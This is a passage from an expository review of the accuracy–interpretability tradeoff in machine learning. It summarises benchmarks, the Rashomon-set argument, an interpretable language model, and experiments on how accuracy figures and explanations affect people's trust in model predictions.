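Recall and precision form the accuracy group. The user puts recall first because missing a cancer is worse than a false alarm. In the interpretability group, violations of monotonicity constraints come first and model size second. A violation is a case where the model contradicts domain knowledge about the direction of an effect, for instance by predicting a lower risk when a known risk factor goes up. Lower is better for both interpretability measures, and the tolerance is 0.01 throughout.

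In the accuracy group, the two classifiers count as tied on recall, and C2 has better precision. In the interpretability group, C2 has fewer constraint violations, so size is not compared. C2 is better in both groups and therefore dominates C1. A plain Pareto comparison on all four measures would have kept both classifiers, since C1 has better recall and is smaller.

The hybrid thus shortens the list by using preferences the user has stated. It also hides some drawbacks. In 1,000 cancer patients, C2 would miss ten more than C1, though it would raise 287 fewer false alarms. C2 is also two thirds larger. A doctor might well accept this trade-off, but should probably see the figures first.

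The result is also sensitive to small changes. If C1's recall were 0.62, C1 would win the accuracy group and neither classifier would dominate. The recall gap in the example exactly equals the tolerance, and floating-point arithmetic makes 0.61 − 0.60 slightly more than 0.01, so a program that applied the rule literally would already give the accuracy group to C1.

The user can also order one group and use Pareto comparison in the other. With the original numbers, C2 wins whichever group the user orders. If C1's recall is 0.62, C1 wins when the user orders only the accuracy group, and C2 wins when they order only the interpretability group. Freitas leaves these decisions to the user, ideally someone who knows the subject and will act on the predictions.

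The reverse arrangement uses Pareto comparison inside each group and puts the groups in order of priority. A model wins if it dominates the other in the first group, and the second group matters only if neither does. Freitas points out that this method needs no tolerance. It cannot choose between the classifiers in the cancer example, because neither dominates the other in either group. It can still produce cycles. Suppose Z dominates X on the accuracy measures, while Y neither dominates nor is dominated by X or Z on those measures. If X dominates Y and Y dominates Z on the interpretability measures, then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X.

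Freitas proposes the framework in a position paper and leaves building and testing such algorithms to future work. Until someone does that, the safest use of the hybrid is probably to shorten a long Pareto front while keeping the discarded models available for the user to inspect.

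## How much accuracy an interpretable model gives up

A combined index affects which model is chosen only when accuracy and interpretability conflict. If the most accurate candidate is also the easiest to understand, it ranks first on any sensible index. Researchers disagree about how common and how large the conflict is. Freitas assumes a real conflict in an example of two decision trees with 92% and 95% accuracy. Others argue that on many problems a readable model is almost as accurate as the best alternative.

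### Many good models, some of them simple

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies to a 2001 paper by the statistician Leo Breiman. Breiman thought that accurate models generally had to be complex, and he called this conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma. In the same paper he described the Rashomon effect, in which many different models often fit a dataset about equally well. Rudin argues that the Rashomon effect undermines the Occam dilemma, because some of the many good models are likely to be simple.

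The Rashomon set collects those models:

R = all models f in F with error(f) ≤ (lowest error in F) + ε

F is a class of models, such as decision trees up to a certain size, and R is the set of models in F whose accuracy is within a small margin ε of the best. The user takes the most interpretable model in R and never has to say how much accuracy a gain in interpretability is worth. This method puts accuracy first, with ε as the tolerance, so the user still has to choose ε. But if a simple model comes within a tenth of a point of the best, almost any sensible margin will include it.

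Earlier work by Lesia Semenova, Rudin and Ronald Parr, which Rudin summarises, gives a reason to expect a simple model in R. Suppose R contains a ball, meaning every function within some distance δ of a central function. Suppose also that each function in the complex class has a simpler function within δ of it. Then the simpler function near the centre is in the ball, and therefore in R, so it is nearly as accurate as the best model. If R contains several balls that don't overlap, each has its own simple model.

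Noise makes R large. If two loan applicants have identical records but only one repays, no model can predict both outcomes correctly from the records. Small differences between models then hardly matter. Suppose an outcome follows the curve 2x + 0.1x² for x between −1 and 1, plus random scatter with a variance of 1. The true curve has a mean squared error of 1, and the straight line 2x has an error of at most 1.01. Without the scatter, the curve's error would be 0, and the line would be visibly wrong. Noise also makes complex models do worse on new cases, which gives analysts another reason to choose simpler kinds of model.

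The argument shows when a simple model is likely, but it doesn't guarantee one for a particular dataset. "Simpler" is also relative here. A degree-six polynomial is simpler than a degree-nine one, but few people could interpret either.

Rudin's best historical evidence comes from Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit-scoring models at Fair Isaac and published a comment on Breiman's paper. Hoadley found that all his models with 27 to 36 characteristics performed the same on the test sample, and that adding adjustments for particular groups of applicants didn't help. His scorecard also slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights that a colleague had built on the same data. Breiman replied that the Fair Isaac method was an exception, but Rudin thinks it is the norm.

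Hoadley's result is good evidence that many models can be equally accurate, but weaker evidence that very short models can be among them. A scorecard with 27 characteristics is already long, and we can't tell from the result how one with five would have done.

Rudin had a similar experience when her team predicted manhole fires and explosions in New York, using dispatchers' notes and records of underground cables going back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. The power engineers could read the logistic regression models, and their comments helped the team fix problems in the data. Interpretability therefore led to better predictions, a benefit that a comparison on a fixed dataset would not show.

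Rudin disagrees with Breiman partly about what counts as simple. She calls a model simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, which includes generalised additive models (GAMs). A GAM adds up a separate curve for each feature, so the predicted risk of reoffending can fall with age and then level off, while a linear model's prediction has to change by the same amount with each year of age. She also points out that Breiman judged decision trees by CART, his own 1984 algorithm, which builds a tree one split at a time and doesn't search for the best tree overall. He gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, but CART may have failed to find a better tree.

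Rudin acknowledges that the argument has an important limit, because some problems have almost no noise. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, for example, and huge neural networks have easily outperformed other models on images and language. Steinle objects to the whole approach on these grounds, saying it is unclear how to define trustworthiness when an opaque model, one that people can't read, is far more accurate than any interpretable one. The user could widen ε until a simple model qualifies, but that would sacrifice accuracy for interpretability, which the method was supposed to avoid.

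### Gaps on tables of data

Most of the evidence comes from tabular data, with one row per case and one column per feature. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an early finding by Hand that simple models often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets. The loss can still be noticeable. If predictive power means improvement over a naive baseline, and a complex model raises accuracy from 50% to 90%, a simple model with 90% of that predictive power reaches 86%.

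*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed published comparisons on real tabular data and concluded that using a GAM loses only a modest amount of accuracy in many applications, and that GAMs do particularly well on smaller datasets. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that GAMs lose accuracy when the outcome depends mainly on combinations of many features. For example, if a drug is dangerous only for old patients with kidney disease who also take a second drug, a sum of separate curves, one for each feature, cannot capture the danger exactly.

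An average over datasets hides how much the loss in accuracy varies between them. *XNNTab* (2025) introduces a neural network of the same name that uses a sparse autoencoder to break its internal representation into features people can interpret. The paper compares it with three opaque models and two traditional interpretable ones. The scores are F1 averaged over the classes, and dataset names are abbreviated as in the paper.

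| Dataset | Best opaque model | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XNNTab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD | 0.815 | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.795 |
| CH | 0.751 | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.752 |
| CR | 0.716 | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.700 |
| SB | 0.957 | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.948 |
| CO | 0.942 | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.878 |
| GE | 0.638 | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.634 |
| CA | 0.974 | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.955 |

Logistic regression is only 0.015 behind the best opaque model in F1 on CR, but the better of the two traditional models is 0.19 behind on GE. The choice of traditional model also matters, since logistic regression is the better one on CR and SB but very poor on CO, GE and CA. XNNTab closes most of the gaps, although it is 0.064 behind on CO. F1 scores don't measure whether it is as easy to follow as a small tree.

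The size of the gap can also depend on the measure of accuracy. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) studied two public-policy problems: predicting which Portuguese students would fail, and which houses in King County, Washington, were worth at least $645,000. On both, the most accurate opaque model beat the most accurate interpretable one by less than one percentage point.

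Tax assessors in the housing example can inspect only a quarter of the houses, so they need a model whose top-ranked quarter contains as many houses above the threshold as possible. The share above the threshold was 85% for the best opaque model and 78% for the best interpretable one, a difference of 70 houses per 1,000 inspections. On the student data, both models scored 77%. An analyst who looked only at overall accuracy would have found no conflict between accuracy and interpretability in either case.

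Newer interpretable methods compare well with strong opaque ones. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) tested an additive model with interactions on TALENT, a large collection of tabular problems. It ranked in the top third against 29 other methods for predicting numbers and 32 for classification, though the rank doesn't measure how far its accuracy was from the best method's. They also report that additive structure helps when the test data differ systematically from the training data. If that holds more widely, ordinary held-out tests exaggerate how much accuracy an interpretable model gives up in real use, where conditions change.

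*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) reports accuracies on 55 of TALENT's classification datasets. Its three interpretable versions averaged 82.79% to 82.88%, compared with 82.91% for their closest opaque counterpart and 83.33% for the best version of the underlying model. These differences are tiny, but the interpretable versions also change the model very little. They show how much weight each training case gets in a prediction, but a neural network still computes the similarities behind those weights.

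### The 2026 benchmark of interpretable methods

Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, ran what they believe is the most extensive comparison of interpretable methods to date. They started with the 450 datasets of the Penn Machine Learning Benchmark and removed synthetic and unsuitable ones. This left 137 regression problems, where the task is to predict a number, and 79 two-class classification problems, for a total of 216.

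The paper tests nine methods on regression and seven on classification. Four methods appear in both lists, so the paper's sixteen methods include only twelve distinct ones. In each of four rounds, half the data is used for training, a quarter for tuning and a quarter for testing. The paper limits decision trees to a depth of six because deeper trees typically have hundreds or thousands of nodes. It measures accuracy with R² for regression and F1 for classification.

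On regression the methods fell into three groups:

- Explainable boosting machines (EBMs) came first. An EBM is a kind of GAM that can also include interactions between pairs of features.
- Symbolic regression, an additive neural network and polynomial regression came next. Symbolic regression was close enough to EBMs that a direct comparison of their scores found no significant difference.
- Linear models, decision trees and k-nearest neighbours, which predicts from the most similar training cases, came last.

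The simplest equations fall behind on regression, mainly when the relationship is curved. When one feature tracks the outcome closely, all the methods do about equally well. Symbolic regression did very well on small datasets but less well on large ones. Billa and colleagues ruled out a lack of computing time as the cause and suspect that the rule for selecting an equation favoured short ones too strongly. If they are right, keeping an equation short reduces accuracy more on larger datasets, because more data makes it possible to fit finer patterns, which a short equation leaves out.

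On classification tasks, EBMs had a slight lead and naive Bayes did badly, but the other models' results overlapped too much to rank. Billa and colleagues then tried to predict which model would do best from properties of the dataset, such as its size, its number of features and the overlap between classes. This worked for regression, but for classification the predictions were rarely better than guessing the average difference between models. For classification, they recommend fitting several models and comparing them.

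They suggest that classification depends on where the boundary between the classes falls, which varies too much from dataset to dataset for one method to keep an advantage. A straight line and a wavy curve can classify nearly every case the same way. They also found no ranking of the methods when they scored the predicted probabilities, so its absence isn't just a side effect of counting right and wrong answers.

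The benchmark also allows a direct comparison of smaller and larger trees. Standard decision trees and GOSDT, which searches for the best small tree, produce the same kind of model, so their node counts are comparable. GOSDT's trees were much smaller and only slightly less accurate. The main drawback was that GOSDT took about a hundred times as much computing time, which is usually worthwhile for someone who will use the tree for years.

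Billa and colleagues also tested regression models on a range of outcomes missing from the training data. The top methods kept their ranks, while decision trees and polynomial regression dropped. A decision tree can therefore be a poor choice, even if it is easy to read, when future cases will differ from the training data.

The study includes no opaque models, though, which greatly limits what it can add to the dispute between Rudin and Breiman. It can show how much accuracy a user loses by insisting on a linear equation when an EBM is available, but not how much the user loses by choosing the EBM over a large neural network or a boosted forest. Its conclusion that modern interpretable methods "can achieve competitive predictive accuracy" therefore needs support from other comparisons.

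### Earlier measurements

A 2018 experiment used support vector machines, which separate two classes with a boundary that depends on only some of the training cases, called support vectors. The researchers treated a model with fewer support vectors as more interpretable. On an artificial problem, choosing by accuracy alone would have picked a needlessly complicated model with 51 support vectors. It was 100% accurate, but so was a model with 25, and one with only 9 was 99% accurate.

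They saw no general trade-off across all the models they tried, on this dataset or on two medical datasets, but allowed that one might exist along the Pareto front. A trade-off matters there because nobody choosing a model would consider the bad ones. Including hundreds of bad models in a plot can also hide a trade-off among the good ones.

*A Machine Learning Model Selection Considering Tradeoffs between Accuracy and Interpretability* (2022) reports a 97% improvement in interpretability with a 2.5% drop in accuracy for a neural network that predicts the fuel economy of cars. It measures interpretability by the number of arithmetic operations needed to make a prediction, where fewer is better. A linear model with ten features, for example, scores 19 because it needs ten multiplications and nine additions. The 97% is the reduction in the number of operations, and the 2.5% is the rise in the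 network's average error, from 1.89 to about 1.94 miles per gallon.

A network with 97% fewer operations is smaller, but nobody tested whether people understood it better. Trading accuracy for a smaller model was also unnecessary on this dataset. A linear model tree, which splits the cases into groups and fits a linear equation to each, had an average error of 1.889, marginally better than the full network's 1.890. It needs only about 13 operations by the paper's formula.

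The same paper's classification results show how much the problem matters. The table gives each model's best accuracy, with the number of operations in brackets.

| Dataset | Decision tree | Neural network | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 96.7% (17) | 83.3% (61) | 98.7% (252) |
| Diabetes | 75.4% (27) | 75.7% (1,038) | 77.1% (5,712) |
| Handwritten digits | 79.0% (151) | 94.9% (10,719) | 96.0% (97,500) |

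On diabetes, a noisy medical problem, the tree's accuracy is less than two points below that of a model with about 200 times as many operations. On handwritten digits, where the right answer is nearly always clear, it is 17 points behind. This is the pattern Rudin describes, though three datasets are too few to prove it. Cutting the digits network from 10,719 operations to 3,879 lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. The paper counts this cut as a 64% improvement in interpretability, though even 3,879 operations are too many for anyone to follow by hand.

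### Language models

Rudin expects simple models to be less accurate than complex ones on problems like language. In August 2026 the company Guide Labs tried a different approach with Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters that is built to show what led to each word it produces. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the model.

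Just before the output, the model's internal state passes through a layer of concepts. An automated system drew names for more than 33,000 of them from millions of documents, and the model learns about three times as many unnamed ones. The score for each possible next word is an exact sum of contributions from at most 32 named concepts, at most 128 unnamed ones and a remainder that belongs to no concept.

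Madsen and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy by training small models with and without the concept layer, using two designs and a roughly thousandfold range of computing. They report a small loss that stays constant with scale. This is the fairest comparison in the paper, because the two versions share the same data and training method, but it is hard to extrapolate because the concept layer made up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models and only 4% in Steerling-8B. In the fitted curves, the interpretable versions improve faster with more computing, which Madsen and colleagues attribute to the burden of the concept layer on the smallest models, not to a real advantage.

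The full-sized model, Steerling-8B, was compared with other groups' models of similar size. Its base version averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, about 11% lower than the mean of 57.8% for six other models, which ranged from 48.2% to 67.3%. The gap was wider after training to follow instructions, when Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, about 26% lower than the mean of 45.4% for five other models.

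The other base models used 2 to 16 times as much computing, so some of the gap is probably due to this model's having less training. We can't tell from these scores how much is due to the concept layer. Comparison with an otherwise identical eight-billion-parameter model without the layer would show the layer's effect much better.

Removing the remainder would make every prediction run entirely through concepts, but Madsen and colleagues kept it because the model lost too much capability without it. In the instruction-tuned model, the remainder accounts for about 11% of the total size of the contributions. Much of the other 89% may come from unnamed concepts, since the measure counts those too.

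Steerling-8B is also interpretable in a narrower sense than a small decision tree. A user can see which concepts raised the score of a word, but can't predict what the model will do by reading it as a whole. So it doesn't extend the argument for simple models to language. It suggests that a large model can show some of the concepts behind its answers with a moderate loss of accuracy. This helps a user investigate a particular answer, but is less useful for deciding in advance whether to rely on the model.

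### Whether the "interpretable" models are easier to understand

A benchmark can measure the accuracy gap between two models quite precisely, at least on data like its own, but not how much interpretability the user gains in return for lower accuracy. For that it uses a proxy or simply labels some kinds of model interpretable. Billa and colleagues use proxies, counting coefficients in linear models and nodes in trees, but they don't compare interpretability across different kinds of model because they know of no objective way to do it.

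The choice of proxy for interpretability can affect conclusions about the trade-off. Billa and colleagues cite Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, as strong evidence that the trade-off is weaker than people assume, especially for GAMs. They also note that the study's criteria gave decision trees a low score for interpretability, whereas Breiman gave them an A+. Someone who agrees with Breiman might draw a different conclusion from the same accuracies.

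GAMs may be less interpretable than is usually assumed. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that EBMs and similar models often learn shapes so irregular that a practitioner can't interpret them or check them against existing knowledge. His alternative restricts the effect of each pair of features to a simple, smooth hill or dip. On six benchmarks, it matched the accuracy of standard GAMs and came close to that of GAMs with interactions. So a model that people can check may give up somewhat more accuracy than the EBM results suggest, though the loss was still small on these datasets.

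Bell and colleagues tested understanding directly, with 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in property. Each participant saw one opaque and one interpretable model, and tried to predict a model's output for a given student or house and to name its most important feature. On average, the opaque models were not statistically significantly harder to understand, and participants found the interpretable ones more confusing. Many of those who saw a decision tree named the feature at the top, even when another was more important.

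This result seriously challenges any index that gives a tree a high score just because it is a tree. But the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the models were equally easy to understand, and each participant did each task only once per model. Bell and colleagues also admit that the question about the most important feature confused some participants, who answered for the particular student or house instead of the model as a whole.

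The prediction task has a different weakness. People who work in property can often guess that a house is expensive, and their guess will usually match an accurate model's output even if they know nothing about the model. Neither task required participants to find a mistake in a model, although the chance to catch mistakes is the main reason to give up accuracy for a model people can read.

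## Experiments on what makes people trust a model

If trust worked like a combined index, people would trust a model more when it was more accurate and when it was easier to understand. Researchers have tested both predictions by giving people a model's advice and varying what they could see about the model. Higher accuracy usually raises trust. Simpler models and explanations have weaker and less predictable effects, and sometimes lower trust.

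The answer also depends on what the researchers count as trust. They use three kinds of measure:

- self-reported trust, which people state on a rating scale;
- reliance, which is how often people follow the model's predictions;
- appropriate reliance, which means following the model when it is right and not when it is wrong.

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases right. One user follows it every time, while another follows the 80 correct predictions and overrules the 20 wrong ones. The second user relies on the model less and makes no mistakes, but both might give it the same trust rating.

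### Stated and observed accuracy

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) ran the largest experiments on accuracy, reported in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*. They asked participants to predict whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again. Each participant made a prediction, saw the model's prediction and could then change their own. The main measure of reliance was how often participants switched to the model's prediction after disagreeing with it.

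In the first experiment, 1,994 people saw the same model predictions for the same 40 dates. Some heard nothing about the model's accuracy, and others heard that it was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% on earlier data. All four figures were true, because the researchers had built four models that happened to agree on these 40 dates. Halfway through, everyone learned that the model had got 80% of the first 20 dates right. The table shows how much of the variation between people was associated with the stated accuracy.

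| Measure | Before feedback | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| Switching to the model's answer | 6.1% | 1.4% |
| Self-reported trust | 4.9% | 0.8% |

Stated accuracy therefore had a modest effect, which shrank once people learned how well the model had done on the cases they saw. Before that feedback, nearly all the clear differences were between people told that the model's accuracy was 90% or 95% and people told 60%, 70% or nothing. An index that gives every point of accuracy the same weight would not predict this pattern.

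A second experiment, with 757 people, compared stated accuracies of 60% and 90%. When the model got every date right, people who had heard the higher figure still followed it more. When it got only 55% right, Yin and colleagues could no longer detect an effect of the stated figure. A third experiment, with 1,042 people, widened the gap to 50% against 90%, and the stated figure then affected reliance even when the observed accuracy was 55%. So low observed accuracy probably weakens the effect of a stated accuracy without removing it. Observed accuracy affected reliance whichever figure people had heard.

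The same data suggest that people compare the model with themselves. They tended to trust it more after learning that it had beaten their score, unless it had fallen far short of its stated accuracy. If so, a model of a given accuracy will earn more trust from a poor forecaster than from a good one.

People can also respond to an accuracy figure without understanding it. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), Lai and Tan asked people to detect deception with a model's help. Stating any accuracy made people more willing to accept the model's predictions, even if the figure was 50%, which is no better than chance when two answers are equally likely. Explaining the 50% figure in terms of frequencies almost removed its effect.

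Later results make this effect look less dependable. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), also about detecting deception, found that an accuracy statement and a set of guidelines did not significantly raise trust. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) used familiar analogies to explain what an accuracy figure means. People understood the figure better, but this did not necessarily improve how they relied on the system.

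Even an improvement that people notice may not increase their trust. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), some participants corrected an image detector's mistakes, and its accuracy rose for some of them. Those who saw the rise agreed more strongly that the detector was updating correctly, but the researchers detected no effect on trust. People who made corrections trusted the detector less than people who only watched, perhaps because correcting mistakes draws attention to them.

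### Accuracy and explanations together

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, varied accuracy and explanations in the same experiment. Participants judged whether each of 15 tweets was offensive, first without help and then with a classifier's labels beside them. The classifier's accuracy was 97%, 76% or 3%. The 3% version came from training a good classifier on reversed labels.

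Some participants also saw four highlighted words in each tweet as an explanation. These were either the words that determined the classifier's label, which made the explanation faithful, or words picked at random. The researchers measured self-reported trust with a 19-item questionnaire. They measured reliance as the share of opportunities in which people changed their answer to match a wrong label. After exclusions, 286 participants remained, about 32 in each of the nine groups.

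| Accuracy | Highlighted words | Self-reported trust | Moved to a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | faithful | 2.7 | 36% |
| 97% | random | 2.7 | 17% |
| 97% | none | 3.0 | 6% |
| 76% | faithful | 2.6 | 12% |
| 76% | random | 2.2 | 13% |
| 76% | none | 2.6 | 11% |
| 3% | faithful | 1.9 | 7% |
| 3% | random | 2.0 | 7% |
| 3% | none | 2.0 | 9% |

No group rated a less accurate classifier above a more accurate one, and explanations never raised the ratings. At 97% accuracy, even faithful explanations lowered them. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people expect human-like reasons and are disappointed by a list of words that merely correlate with the label.

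The two measures of trust give opposite results for the best classifier. People who saw faithful explanations rated it lower than people who saw none, but were six times as likely to follow it when it was wrong. The 36% figure is uncertain, though, because a classifier this accurate makes at most about one mistake in 15 tweets, so each person had roughly one chance to be misled. The researchers also call this measure ambiguous and highly variable. If the result holds up, explanations can make people rely more on wrong answers while reporting less trust.

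Participants also rated the 3% classifier as much less predictable than the 97% one, although the two were equally predictable because they always gave opposite labels. Anyone who noticed this could have reversed the 3% classifier's labels and scored 97%. The low ratings reflect how often people disagreed with the classifier, which is a sensible guide to its accuracy but has little to do with understanding the classifier.

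### Simple models with visible workings

Highlighting words in a tweet makes a model only slightly interpretable. A short model that people can read in full is closer to what indices reward. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) tested this kind of model in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model that used either two or eight features. They saw either the model's coefficients or only its predictions. For ordinary apartments, all versions made the same predictions, so only the presentation differed.

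In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature model with its coefficients were clearly the best at guessing their model's predictions, so by that test it was the most interpretable version. Yet they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. Their reported confidence in the model was higher, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but that difference was no longer significant when the second experiment repeated the first with lower prices and 750 new people.

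More worryingly, people who could see the model's coefficient for bathrooms stayed closer than those who could not to a price that was almost certainly far too high. The price was for a test apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, which the model valued at $1.5 million because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. People with the readable two-feature model put the apartment at $1.48 million on average.

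In the third experiment, people gave their own prices before they saw the model, and readable models no longer made them worse at correcting mistakes. The problem returned in the fourth experiment, except among people who saw a message pointing out the unusual apartments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the coefficients overloaded people, who then overlooked the strange layout. Better presentation might solve much of the problem. But a readable model did not by itself help people catch its errors, and helping them do so is a large part of the case for including interpretability in an index.

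People also relied on the model too little in some cases and too much in others. They would have been more accurate on ordinary apartments if they had followed the model more closely. But on one apartment that the model overpriced, people with a model did worse than people without one.

Zhang, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *Towards an Integrated Evaluation Framework for XAI*, found a result that conflicts with the usual proxy measures. At Cardiff University, 57 psychology students learned to sort wines into two regions by their chemistry. They were told that an AI system had done the same task with nearly perfect accuracy. Three groups each had the help of a decision tree, which was one, two or three questions deep depending on the group, and a fourth group had no tree.

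Students with deeper trees trusted the AI system more and felt they understood more. The deepest tree took about three times as long to use as the shallowest, and the groups with trees sorted the wines about equally well. Students without a tree generally trusted the system more than those with the two shallower trees, so a very simple explanation may produce less trust than no explanation.

An index based on node count would rank these trees in the opposite order. But the trees were approximations of an opaque system, and a deeper tree also matched that system more closely. The students may have valued the closer match rather than the extra questions. The groups were also small, with about 14 people each. Even a tree of depth three has at most 15 nodes, so the result doesn't suggest that anyone would prefer a tree with hundreds.

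More information does not always bring more trust either. Lahav and colleagues asked 14 doctors to rate their confidence in a heart-failure model, expecting different kinds of evidence to reinforce each other. When the evidence was about the model as a whole, the longest sequence of evidence produced less confidence than shorter ones. When it was about individual patients, being able to change a patient's features and see how the predicted risk changed seemed to help most, and learning whether the patient had survived added less. Thirty machine-learning experts had predicted the reverse. The team said it needed more participants for statistically significant results, so these findings are tentative, but they suggest that people who build models are poor judges of what will persuade users.

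### Knowing when to follow the model

Raising trust in a model is useful only if the model is trustworthy. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, distinguish raising trust from calibrating it, which means matching trust to how likely the model is to be right. They point out that Lai and Tan's participants were right only 51% of the time, against 87% for the model. Anything that pushed people towards the model would have improved their decisions, even if they followed right and wrong predictions equally readily. The various aids made people accept more of the model's wrong predictions as well as more of its right ones.

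One experiment tested whether people rely on a model more when it is more likely to be right. It used a task on which people and the model were closer in accuracy, predicting whether someone in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000. The 72 participants got 65% right alone, and the model got 75%. Some participants saw a confidence score for each case, such as "correct 9 times out of 10" on similar people. They switched to the model's prediction much more often when its confidence was above 80%, while participants who didn't see the scores relied on it about equally at every confidence level.

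This was better calibration, but it did not make the final decisions more accurate. Cases that were hard for the model were usually hard for people too, so those who rightly doubted the model had no better answer of their own. A follow-up replaced the scores with charts of each feature's contribution to the prediction and found no sign of calibration. Only nine people saw the charts, far too few to rule out a useful effect.

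Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025) found a similar difference between accuracy figures and explanations in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*. They asked 196 people to imagine choosing software to recognise handwritten digits. One model scored 99% on a first measure and 80% on validation data, and the other scored 95% and 90%. The paper calls the first measure test accuracy but treats it like training accuracy, which a model can raise by memorising. People rated the second model as more trustworthy, so they could use a fairly subtle difference in the figures once someone had explained it.

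About half of the participants also saw pictures that marked the cases on which a model was uncertain or easy to fool. They trusted a model with few such cases more than a model with many, although both had the same accuracy figures. This is weaker evidence of calibration than Newen and colleagues take it to be, because an overconfident model would also have few uncertain cases. Of the 85 people who explained their choice, 36 based it on the amount of uncertainty, and 29 considered whether the examples marked as uncertain were hard to read.

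The pictures did not significantly increase satisfaction or trust compared with the plain figures. The paper reports significantly more mistrust of the pictures, but the p-value was 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Because the study used only ratings, it supports the earlier finding that accuracy figures affect self-reported trust but does not show whether people would have relied on the better model.

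### A formula for trust from people's decisions

Schmidt and Biessmann (2019), in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, proposed replacing both ratings and proxy measures with a record of what people do. To measure interpretability, they give people an explanation without the model's prediction and ask them to label a case themselves. The faster people answer, and the more closely their answers track the model's, the better the explanation:

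ITR = I(human answers, model predictions) / t

Here ITR is the information transfer rate and t is the average time per answer. I is the mutual information, the number of bits one set of answers gives about the other. The quality of an explanation method is how much this rate rises when people see its explanations. In tests on book descriptions and film reviews, explanations more than doubled people's productivity.

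Their measure of trust divides two such rates:

trust = ITR with the model's predictions / ITR with the true answers

A score above 1 means that people's answers follow the model more closely than the truth. Suppose a task has two equally common answers and the model is right 90% of the time. Someone who copies the model scores 1.88, while someone who is also right 90% of the time but makes mistakes unrelated to the model's scores 0.60. Copying a model that is right only 75% of the time gives a score of 5.3. The score is highest for people who blindly follow a bad model, so it is better read as a measure of over-reliance than of trust.

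Even for that purpose, the measure has two faults. Schmidt and Biessmann say it accounts for how long people take to decide, but if both rates come from the same set of answers, the time is the same in each and cancels out. Mutual information is also high for any dependable link, including a negative one, so a person who contradicted the 90% model every time would also score 1.88. Counting how often people accept wrong predictions and reject right ones would be simpler and harder to misread.

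### Whether trust needs interpretability at all

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues that the emphasis on interpretability is a mistake in principle. Doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and patients come to trust a pacemaker as it keeps working. His argument has five steps:

1. A model is a tool that gives the same output whenever it gets the same input. Trusting it can only mean expecting it to behave in certain ways.
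2. The user should therefore state a contract, which says what the model must do, on what kind of data, and what counts as success.
3. Trustworthiness is the probability that the model will fulfil the contract, given the available evidence about its behaviour.
4. Someone who can run the model at will can measure its performance on any task and any data, and so can gather this evidence without looking inside. Interpretability is therefore not necessary.
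5. Knowledge of the workings alone is not enough once models become complex. Programmers test their code as well as reading it, and for some programs no one can work out the behaviour without running them. Interpretability is therefore not sufficient.

The fifth step is the less controversial one, and Shen allows an exception for simple models and simple contracts. Even in those cases, reading has limits. Someone who reads a small decision tree for loans knows exactly which applicants it will approve, but needs data to find out whether those applicants repay.

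The best reply is to the fourth step. Running a model produces predictions, but to check them a user also needs the correct answers for cases like those the model will be used on. A hospital that buys a model from another hospital may not have those answers. Shen accepts that the user then has only indirect evidence and must infer how the model will behave. He also accepts that interpretability can work with less data and can help when the contract is vague. But these situations are not rare, and a user who could already test a model on plenty of future cases would have little need for a theory of when to trust it.

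Reading a model can give its developers a reason to run a particular test. The developers of the newsgroup classifier that relied on message headers could in principle have exposed the flaw without looking inside the model, by testing it on posts with the headers removed. But they needed a reason to run that test, and the list of words behind the model's predictions gave them one. Similarly, in one of Shen's own examples, an analysis showed that an image model relied on spoons to recognise chocolate sauce. A user could then predict its mistakes on pictures of spoons without sauce and of sauce without spoons.

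So Shen is right that trust doesn't strictly require interpretability, but his argument still makes it very useful in practice for finding out what to test. The apartment experiments cast some doubt on that use, because people who could see the $350,000 coefficient were worse at correcting the error it caused. But the participants were members of the public answering a short online survey, and an expert who spends a week with a model might do much better.

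### What the experiments mean for an index

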